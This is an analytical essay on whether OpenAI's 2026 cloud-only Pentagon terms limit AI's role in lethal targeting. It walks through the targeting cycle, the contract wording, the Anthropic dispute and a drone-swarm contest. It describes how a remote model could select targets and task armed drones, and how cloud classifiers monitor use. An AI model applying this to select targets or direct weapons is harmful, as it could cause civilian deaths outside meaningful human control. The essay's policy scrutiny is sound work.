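# Does Keeping AI in the Cloud Limit Its Role in Lethal Targeting?

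## How a military strike is decided

In February 2026 OpenAI said publicly that its AI models could not power fully autonomous weapons for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), partly because the models would run only in the cloud and never on a weapon. A model in a data centre can still help people find, propose and rank targets. The effect of the restriction therefore depends on how militaries decide on a strike and how much of that work they do far from the weapon.

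Cloud deployment means running a model in a data centre that users reach over a network, which may be a closed, classified one. Edge deployment means running it on a device in the field, such as a drone, a vehicle or a missile. Neither term specifies what the model is used for. A decision-support system is software that gathers or analyses information, or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person. It can run in the cloud or at the edge. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

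The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. US forces divide it into six steps: find a possible target, fix its identity and exact position, track it, target it (choose a means of attack and decide whether to use it), engage it, and assess the damage. These steps form the fast, final part of a longer process, the joint targeting cycle. "Joint" means that several armed services take part. During this cycle, staff officers develop, check, nominate and rank targets, obtain approval for them, and assign each one to a weapon.

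The most detailed public account of this process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the most senior US officers. They have since replaced that edition, and according to an index of manuals from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025), only holders of a military access card can open the current ones online. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that officers on a ten-day course still learn the same six phases of the targeting cycle and the same six steps of the kill chain. The phases are the commander's guidance, the development and ranking of targets, the analysis of possible weapons, the commander's decision, the mission (which includes the kill chain), and a final assessment. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, describes for the Modern War Institute a four-part variant that the Army uses at brigade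 and division level: decide, detect, deliver and assess. In this variant, staff decide what they are looking for before the search begins.

### Planned and sudden targets

Some targets are planned before the day of the attack, and others are identified during it. Work on planned targets, which the manuals put under "deliberate targeting", can start long before a war. Regional US commands keep databases of possible targets in peacetime, and a commander who receives a new mission normally inherits a list of targets and sometimes finished files on them. Once fighting begins, planning is done in days. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's sample agenda for the board that coordinates targeting, the commander gives broad guidance for the next 72 hours, and the air, land and sea forces present their operations for the next 24.

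"Dynamic targeting" deals with targets that appear suddenly, within the current 24-hour period. The time available can be very short. It depends on how long the target stays exposed, which staff have to estimate in each case. In 2017 the US officer Mike Benitez recalled that in the early 1990s it had seemed "crazy" to expect aircraft to hit a newly found target in under ten minutes. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022) cites his remark to show how much the process had sped up since.

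The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says that planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and that a building can be discovered an hour before someone wants to bomb it. It therefore calls it a mistake to equate planned targets with buildings and sudden ones with vehicles. The same legal rules and general standards of evidence apply to planned and sudden targets. But the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know a sudden target in less detail at the time of the attack, so long as the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements.

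### A planned strike on a missile store

Suppose the enemy may be keeping ballistic missiles in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The process of deciding whether to strike it begins with the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services' forces in the operation. The commander states what the operation must achieve, which kinds of target come first, and who may validate and approve them. In this example, the commander puts missile forces first. Without an objective like that, there would be no reason to attack the warehouse, because according to the Air Force, no target matters merely because it exists.

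An intelligence analyst then works out where the building fits in the enemy's missile force. The Joint Chiefs' example of such a force includes launch vehicles, resupply trucks, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and the roads between them. The analyst asks how soon the loss of the warehouse would reduce missile fire, how long the enemy would need to replace it, and whether other stores could make up for the loss. These questions all assume that the building is a missile store. A camera shows a roof and a loading bay, but the analyst has to infer what goes on inside, and the Air Force concedes that conclusions about a target's function may involve "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning". The analyst records the evidence in an electronic target folder and, once it meets the required standard, the warehouse joins a list of candidate targets.

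The commander can, but does not have to, ask the national intelligence agencies to vet a candidate target when the risk of describing it wrongly is high or when civilians may also be using the site. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because it would overstretch the agencies. A warehouse that might hold fertiliser would be an obvious target to send for vetting, but only if someone had noticed that possibility.

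Target validation, the check that a target is lawful, correctly identified and within the commander's orders, is required. A board or similar body carries it out, advised by a military lawyer (in the US, a staff judge advocate). The lawyer mainly considers whether the warehouse is a military objective and whether the strike would be proportionate. To be a military objective, the warehouse must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, so the answer may change if the enemy moved the missiles out last week. To be proportionate, the strike must not be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The lawyer also advises on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when US forces may use force. Staff keep a separate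 no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

If the warehouse passes, the board adds it to the list of valid targets, or to a restricted list if some condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The air, land or sea commander, or another authorised body, must then nominate it for attack in a particular period. In a step called target prioritisation, staff merge these nominations into one ranked list, which may well be longer than the available forces can handle, and draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line doesn't guarantee whether a target will be attacked, but a warehouse below it will probably not be attacked that day, so the ranking matters to the people nearby as well as to the enemy.

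Meanwhile, specialists known as weaponeers work out how to destroy the building. They enter its size, shape and hardness, together with the height, range and angle of the attack, into a model that predicts the damage each weapon would do. A certified analyst measures the exact point of impact in three dimensions. Other trained staff estimate the harm to civilians for each type of weapon under consideration, because that harm depends partly on the weapon. The commander considers this estimate, but the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding such a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the region, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

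The commander, or a delegate, then approves, rejects or amends the ranked list. Even a lawful and useful strike can be rejected at this stage. If US intelligence is listening to a telephone in the warehouse, for example, bombing the building would end that source of intelligence, and the agencies can ask the commander to weigh the loss. After approval, planners assign an aircraft and a weapon, and the order goes to the unit flying the mission. For a planned target of this kind, the six steps of the kill chain mostly confirm what people have already decided, though the strike can still be changed or cancelled during those steps.

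### The same store, found without warning

Now suppose nobody had listed the warehouse. On the second morning of the war, a drone's camera shows long trucks backing into it. The same people must now answer the same questions inside the kill chain.

**Find.** An analyst decides whether the trucks are worth pursuing. The analyst can flag the site as a potential target needing fast action, pass it to the planners for a later day, keep looking, or discard it. A protected site goes on the no-strike list. This stage is labour-intensive. The Ploughshares Monitor cites an estimate by the journalist David Hambling that it takes a crew of 45 to handle the data from one mission of the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone.

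**Fix.** Analysts turn more sensors on the site to locate it as accurately as the weapon requires. They must positively identify it from visual recognition, electronic signals or other physical evidence. They also estimate how long the opportunity to strike will last, since the trucks may leave in twenty minutes with the missiles aboard.

**Track.** Sensor operators watch the site and anything that leaves it. If they lose a truck behind a hill, they have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again first. They keep tracking until they know whether the attack worked.

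Most of the judgment falls in the **target** step. Operations staff validate the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, with a lawyer on hand. Others estimate the civilian harm, compare the available weapons and make sure no friendly forces are in the way. Then a commander gives or refuses permission to attack. The Joint Chiefs warn that the step can be slow because it has so many requirements, and they recommend coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance. For the most urgent class, "time-sensitive targets", the joint force commander approves the type of target beforehand, says how much risk is acceptable, and can delegate authority for the attack to the command post that has the best information. Part of the decision about the trucks may therefore be made days before they appear.

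That advance guidance can also change how much risk to civilians a commander will accept. The Joint Chiefs say that in a major war the commander may accept a higher risk in order to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while in a limited operation the same risk may call for slower and more detailed coordination. If anyone suspected that the warehouse held chemical warheads, the analyst's confidence in that suspicion would affect how quickly every later step happened.

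**Engage.** The order passes to the operator, here a pilot or a drone crew, who must receive and understand it. The crew and their controllers keep checking the target's identity up to and during the attack. They must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is no longer a lawful target. The crew may see something that the lawyer and the commander did not know about, such as a school bus pulling up.

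**Assess.** Analysts first estimate whether the weapon hit and what it did. A confirmed miss can lead to another attack if the target's priority and the supply of weapons justify one. A fuller assessment later covers damage to the building, the weapon's performance and harm to civilians.

An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can take a target from detection to attack by itself, so these steps don't always involve many people in different buildings. The Joint Chiefs expect coordination and approval to be much shorter in such a case.

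### Where software can enter

Computers were used in nearly every part of this process before the current generation of AI models. In an appendix to the 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs define targeting automation as "decision support technology" and urge commanders to automate steps where they can. The central US target database already replicated automatically across hundreds of points on networks of different security levels, and analysts built their target folders through web services. In September 2021, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall disclosed that the Air Force had used AI for the first time to help identify a target in a live kill chain. An Air Force spokesperson added that people on the intelligence staff had made the final decisions, according to The Ploughshares Monitor.

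The Joint Chiefs add a caution that is more about stale data than faulty machines. In their example, a system can pull in a weather forecast automatically, and an officer can then make a risky decision based on it without knowing how reliable it is or whether a forecaster has looked at it. The same could happen with the warehouse if a commander received last week's report of missiles as current fact.

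In the Modern War Institute article, Crifasi suggests uses for AI throughout the Army's version of the process, from predicting what the enemy will do to pairing weapons with targets and judging damage from images. The table lists comparable ways AI could be used in the warehouse, each with the location that suits it: a data centre for work on large shared records, and a device for work that cannot wait for a network link.

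| Stage | What software could do | Where it would usually run |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the target | Search reports and images, propose the warehouse as a candidate, draft its folder | Data centre |
| Ranking | Sort nominated targets by the commander's priorities | Data centre |
| Choosing a weapon | Predict damage and civilian harm for each option | Data centre or a headquarters computer |
| Find | Pick out the trucks in video or satellite images | Data centre, or the drone if it filters its own images |
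| Fix | Combine sensor reports and refine the coordinates | Data centre or device |
| Track | Follow a truck from one video frame to the next | Usually the device |
| Target | Check the restricted and no-strike lists, compare ways to attack, draft a recommendation | Data centre or a headquarters computer |
| Engage | Pass on the order; steer the weapon | Network for the order, device for the steering |
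| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Data centre |

A broken connection can disrupt this division of labour. The Air Force expects adversaries to keep some ability to deny or degrade US communications, and it wants its people to be able to carry on when cut off from higher command. A crew that was cut off could still use any software on the aircraft, but it would have to do without the data centre until the link came back, unless it had already received the folder, the coordinates and the approval.

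## What the cloud-only promise says and the argument behind it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026 and described it in public the next day. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks. The main public record of the terms is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post that quotes a few clauses of the contract and surrounds them with the company's own explanations. ("Department of War" has been a second official name for the Pentagon since September 2025.)

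### The published terms

OpenAI lists three red lines that rule out using its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States, for directing autonomous weapons, and for "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit scoring. It then describes the protections that are supposed to enforce them.

One is where the model runs. OpenAI calls the arrangement "cloud-only" and says it is not putting its models on edge devices, where someone might use them for autonomous lethal weapons.

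Another safeguard is the safety stack, the trained refusals, automatic filters and monitoring that a supplier (the company providing the model or the cloud service) runs around its model. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over this stack and will not hand over models that lack safety training. The stack includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden ones. OpenAI says that running and updating the classifiers itself lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

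OpenAI will also send engineers with security clearances to help the government, and it says cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". In debates about weapons, a human in the loop is someone who must act before an attack goes ahead, but nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI's staff would see individual strikes, let alone approve them.

Finally, there is the contract, which OpenAI says it could terminate if the government broke the terms.

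OpenAI says the deal will not let the Pentagon power autonomous weapons with its models. It is "confident that this cannot happen", and cites all of these protections together with existing law. Further down, in response to objections from its rival Anthropic, it relies on the cloud alone. It says the deployment covered by the contract could not power fully autonomous weapons because that "would require edge deployment".

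On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced extra wording about the surveillance of Americans but left the wording on weapons unchanged. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That could affect targeting, since these agencies supply much of the intelligence used to choose targets. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract contained any such limit, because it would seem to keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

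### The red line and the clause

The red line on weapons is unconditional: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause is narrower because it bars using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

Both qualifications could narrow what the clause forbids. If a model steered a group of drones while an officer watched a screen, the Pentagon could argue that the model was not directing them "independently". And if no law, regulation or policy requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause forbids nothing in that case. Its reach therefore depends heavily on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The published clause names the directive only when citing its requirement that the military test such systems before deploying them.

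The Pentagon wrote that directive and can rewrite it. OpenAI says a rewrite would make no difference, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, disagreed. "Nothing in what they've released would prevent those policies from being changed going forward," he told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*. The published wording partly supports both. The sentence on testing cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version, but the sentence on human control has no date.

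OpenAI has continued to describe the restriction without qualification. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes its spokesperson Nate Evans, who said in September 2026 that the signed agreement reflected the red lines, including "no use of OpenAI technology" to direct autonomous weapons. Either the contract contains a stricter clause that OpenAI has not published, or the company is describing a qualified clause as if it were unqualified. Outsiders can't tell which, because the copy that the government released under a freedom-of-information lawsuit is heavily redacted. The signing date is also uncertain. The Intercept gives it as 27 February, but *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), published by Axios on 3 March, cites sources who said that nobody had formally signed the pact.

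Some people inside the company thought it had moved too fast. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned on 7 March. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" "deserved more deliberation than they got".

None of this wording restricts the earlier stages of a strike. Under the published terms, an OpenAI model may search intelligence reports for the warehouse that might hold missiles, propose it as a target, draft its folder and move it up the ranked list. The contract's general permission, "all lawful purposes", covers this work. The model is not directing a weapon, and it does not "assume" a decision that needs human approval as long as a commander still approves the list.

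Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, identified this gap within weeks of the deal. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, she points out that decision support and target generation contribute to attacks but fall below the threshold of lethal autonomy, and that neither policy nor law has properly dealt with the civilian harm that may result.

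OpenAI could still refuse such requests through its safety stack, even if the contract permits them. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the public version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. But OpenAI does not commit in its post to making the military version do the same, and a model that refused all such requests would be of little use to a targeting staff.

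### The arrangement that Anthropic turned down

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been on the classified networks first. It agreed to work there in late 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited using the models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon initially accepted these terms.

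That changed in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei gave a practical objection to autonomous weapons, saying that current AI was not reliable enough to power them without endangering both troops and civilians.

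The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* describes a compromise raised during the talks, under which the Pentagon would promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. Claude might put intelligence together before an operation, but it would not make the decision to kill. The account relies on a single unnamed source and does not say which side suggested the compromise. Anthropic rejected it, arguing that modern military networks connect drones to data centres, so the boundary between cloud and edge is gradual. OpenAI accepted a strikingly similar arrangement within hours, according to the news site Hvylya's summary of the article.

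According to The Atlantic's source, the deal collapsed over the analysis of bulk data about Americans, not over the cloud. On the morning of 27 February, Anthropic heard that the Pentagon would drop qualifying phrases such as "as appropriate" from its pledges on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That afternoon, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse Americans' data in bulk, including search histories, movements and card payments.

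The two sides may not have been far apart. On 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here". The email later appeared in a court filing, which Axios described in *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026).

Anthropic was not trying to keep Claude out of targeting either. Neither of its two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, mentions nominating or ranking targets. A company spokesperson said in February that the government used Claude for "a wide variety of intelligence-related use cases", and that the talks over the two limits did not concern current operations. The two companies' published positions hardly differ on using AI to choose targets for people to approve.

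### The Pentagon's objection to supplier limits

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and soon began to question Anthropic's terms. He explained why on a podcast, and SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his comments in detail.

He had tested the terms with scenarios. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against an incoming missile. By Michael's account, Anthropic offered an exception for that case and then another for a drone swarm. He didn't want a list of exceptions because, he said, "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI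 for. On the podcast he added the example of a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and asked who could oppose it.

Anthropic disputes parts of this account. But Amodei's answer to the missile question in early December 2025 outraged Michael, according to people familiar with the administration who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

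A senior official made a related complaint in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, saying that the two forbidden categories had wide grey areas, that the Pentagon could not negotiate every use with a company, and that Claude might unexpectedly block something partway through. The last worry applies to any supplier that controls a model through the cloud. If OpenAI can stop a use that breaks the contract, it can also stop, by mistake or by choice, a use that the Pentagon considers lawful and urgent.

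Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a prominent critic of these deals, told The Intercept she was worried that private corporations were making decisions about warfare, including decisions about guardrails, that should be left to the state. Amodei himself has said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

Michael's examples suit his purpose because they involve machines defending against other machines with only seconds to act, where a strict ban on autonomy would be hard to justify. They are much less relevant to the warehouse, where staff may have days to decide and civilians may be inside. "All lawful use" covers both situations. His argument about unforeseeable uses is a reason for flexible contracts, but it does not by itself show that the government already has adequate rules for those uses.

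### Where the companies stand in late 2026

The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and Anthropic is challenging the exclusion in court. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts reached opposite results.

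In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on both the designation and the wider ban on its products. The judge wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude presented a security risk. The court had earlier signalled that it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v.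 United States Department of War*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

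Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael did not describe which tasks the model performs in Maven, but OpenAI's cloud-only clause had not prevented the use of ChatGPT in the military's main targeting software.

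OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms, but it is not publicly known whether other suppliers' agreements contain a cloud-only clause. In March Michael said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard. In May the Pentagon cleared eight AI and cloud companies to run models on its most classified networks. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, which include OpenAI's classified agreement but not the equivalent ones from Google and xAI. The government had not released those as of September.

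### Four premises

OpenAI concludes from its cloud-only terms that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power fully autonomous weapons. The compromise that Anthropic rejected rested on a broader conclusion, that a model kept in the cloud takes no part in the decision to kill. This broader conclusion needs four premises. OpenAI states the first outright and relies openly on the fourth. The second and third are implicit in the idea that a model can prepare the intelligence for a strike without taking part in the decision.

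If the first premise is false, a model in a data centre could direct a weapon, and only the contract and OpenAI's own monitoring could prevent it. If the second or third is false, OpenAI could fully keep its promise on autonomous weapons while its model largely determined whom the military attacks.

1. *A weapon that selects and attacks alone must carry its model on board.* An enemy can jam the link between a drone and a data centre, and a missile in its last seconds of flight may have no time to wait for an answer. A weapon that has to work under those conditions needs its own software.

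2. *A model kept outside the weapon only advises.* Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to "effectors", the systems that produce a physical result, so it could not launch anything.

3. *A person who receives advice still decides.* A recommendation has no force until a commander approves the strike, and the commander, the lawyer or the crew may know something that the model does not.

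4. *A supplier running the model in the cloud can detect and stop forbidden use.* Every request has to pass through computers on which the supplier's filters can run, and the supplier can update those filters when it discovers a new kind of misuse. It would have far less control over a copy of the model on a drone that had lost its connection.

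## Whether a model in a data centre can direct a weapon

OpenAI's claim that a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment" starts from a real weakness of remote control. A drone receives its orders by radio, and an enemy can drown out that signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. The enemy's transmitter may not need much power, because it is often closer to the drone than the controllers' is. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

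Delay is the other obstacle. A drone has to compress an image from its camera and send it over a network to the data centre, perhaps through a relay aircraft or a satellite. The model then has to process the image, and its answer has to travel back. Suppose this takes 2 to 10 seconds. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) would cover 30 to 150 metres in that time, so a drone that steered towards where the vehicle was when the image was taken would miss.

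Software can reduce the error by predicting where the vehicle will be, but the driver may change speed or direction. If the driver starts braking at 2 metres per second squared just after the camera takes the picture, the vehicle will be 4 metres short of the predicted position after 2 seconds and about 94 metres short after 10. A large warhead might make up for an error of 4 metres, but not one of 94. During the final approach, a small model on the drone that checks the picture many times a second is therefore far more useful than a much more capable model whose output arrives late.

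How much this matters depends on the target and the enemy. The warehouse in the earlier example will be in the same place after 10 seconds, and a missile can fly to its coordinates without an AI model. If links and models speed up so that an answer takes half a second, the moving vehicle will have travelled only 7.5 metres. Some enemies also have little ability to jam links. For years, US crews in Nevada flew armed drones over Afghanistan by satellite link, and a link that carries a pilot's commands can also carry commands from a model.

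### Sharing the work between a remote model and a drone

The last few seconds are also a small part of an attack. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, put to Anthropic a missile scenario in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond. A remote model that took 10 seconds to choose an interceptor would leave 80 for everything else.

Slower attacks leave much more room. Take the trucks at the warehouse, and suppose that three of them drive off while eight armed drones circle nearby. A large model in a data centre and small models on the drones could share the work like this:

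1. The drones send pictures to the data centre. The large model compares them with intelligence reports and concludes that two of the trucks are carrying missiles.
2. The large model assigns three drones to each of those two trucks, keeps two drones in reserve, and plans routes around known air defences.
3. It sends each drone a short order containing the truck's description and last known position, the area in which the drone may attack, and a time limit. Such an order takes up far less data than video, so a brief or poor connection is enough.
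4. The small model on each drone searches the area for a matching truck, follows it and steers the drone into it.
5. Every few minutes, the remaining drones report back and the large model gives them new tasks, for example because one truck has turned round.

If the large model issues new tasks every five minutes, a 10-second delay takes up about 3 per cent of that time. A truck could drive 4.5 kilometres in those five minutes, but the software on the drone can follow it without contacting the data centre.

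In this arrangement, the large model chooses which trucks to attack and the small one only has to recognise them. If the enemy jams the link after step 3, the attack goes ahead, and an officer who changes their mind can no longer call it off. The military could require a person to approve the choice of trucks before the orders go out, and under its present procedures a commander would have to authorise the strike. But that requirement would come from its rules and how it set up the software, since neither jamming nor delay makes a person necessary at that point.

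Nothing on the public record shows that the Pentagon has connected an OpenAI model to armed drones in this way, but some of the components are already in use. Drones in Ukraine can carry out the fourth step. One of them is the Bumblebee, from companies led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Once a person selects a target, the Bumblebee can complete the attack by itself, including the final strike. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, such drones still had short battery lives in early 2026 and were less accurate than skilled human pilots.

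Transformer also reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often run a vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, to make split-second judgements about whether something is a target, while "everything else happens in the cloud". That is close to the division of labour in the truck example, but the article doesn't identify the remote software or say how much of the target selection it does. With the Bumblebee, a person chooses the target. The Ukrainian experience is therefore good evidence that a drone can finish an attack without a large model on board, but much weaker evidence that a remote model has ever picked the target.

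In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about military AI go wrong when they lump different systems together. They use the term "last mile targeting" for weapons that have only limited autonomy or have lost contact with their operators, and discuss it separately from the control of swarms and from weapons that act alone throughout an engagement. Cloud-only deployment keeps a supplier's model out of last-mile targeting, where the link may be gone, but the model can still coordinate a swarm as long as enough of the drones stay connected.

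### The contest for voice-controlled swarms

The Pentagon has been trying to build something like the upper half of this arrangement. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed instructions into commands for a mixed group of drones. The organisers were the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units use one operator per drone and that US commanders can't spare that many troops.

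The organisers planned five phases over about six months, starting with software and then using real vehicles. A company that failed one phase could not enter the next. The later phases were to cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026) quotes an official, Michael Dodd, as saying that the software would "directly impact the lethality" of the drones. In the same announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that this person must always understand what the system is doing and why.

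Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) describes the guidance for companies, which gives examples of orders the software must handle. One places vehicles 1 to 5 in a diagonal formation. Another tells them to hold their position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To carry out the second order, some part of the system has to decide what counts as a threat. Similarly, if an officer says "stop the trucks leaving that warehouse", the software that translates the sentence may have to decide which trucks the officer means and whether "stop" means blocking the road or destroying the trucks. Translating an order can therefore involve choosing targets, unless the software asks the officer or the officer has already marked the trucks on a screen.

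Under the same guidance, the orchestrator must work with "intermittent connectivity" and may eventually have to run at the edge with no access to the cloud. It must also show operators accurately how good their connection is, to prevent "false assumptions of control". OpenAI's restriction would matter if the Pentagon insisted on an orchestrator that could run on a vehicle cut off from the network, because a company that supplied its model only through the cloud could not provide that version.

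A test on 8 January shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which machine or person selected a target. A "brain" drone led three expendable attack drones, which hit three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that the leader drone would "identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both statements could be true if the operator picked the tanks and the drone then found them.

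Most of what is known about the companies in the contest comes from Bloomberg, which relied largely on unnamed people and on records it had seen. OpenAI was a partner in two of the winning bids. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), two people said that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have authority over targets. The other details in the table come from The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* and from Bloomberg articles reprinted by NDTV (*Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*) and UAS Vision (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*).

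| Company | Reported role | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Translating voice commands, as a partner in two bids, one of them led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition | Both bids selected | NDTV |
| SpaceX and xAI | Working together on the whole project | Selected | The Decoder |
| Palantir | Not reported | Selected | UAS Vision |
| Google | Not reported | Selected, then withdrew on 11 February | UAS Vision |
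| Anthropic | Translating a commander's intent and coordinating a fleet of drones | Not selected | NDTV |

Google told the government it lacked resources for the project, but Bloomberg saw records showing that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. Some defence officials also had doubts. They told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands but not control how the drones behave, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reportedly accepted roughly that limit, which is a more relevant safeguard than the model's location because it restricts what the model does. It would be hard to enforce, though, if the orders were as vague as the one about the trucks.

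The contest was still unfinished in November, when the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results on completion (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). So it isn't publicly known which companies reached the targeting phases, or whether the leading systems depend on a remote model. The Pentagon clearly expects to use such systems, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed a command for autonomous warfare. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2 December 2026).

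### "Less a wall and more of a gradient"

Anthropic had objected to a cloud-only compromise on similar grounds. In The Atlantic's account of its reasoning, the distinction between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can form a mesh network, in which each one passes on messages for the others, so one drone with a good connection can link the rest to a data centre. Designers build the drones to survive without that link, but the military will want to keep it whenever possible because the most powerful models run in the data centre.

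If this is right, a drone can change category mid-flight. It might use a large remote model for most of the flight, switch to its small onboard model in areas of heavy jamming, and reconnect on the other side. The supplier of the large model could truthfully say that its product never ran on the drone. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge, as quoted by Transformer, that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud, even if the final one happens on a local machine.

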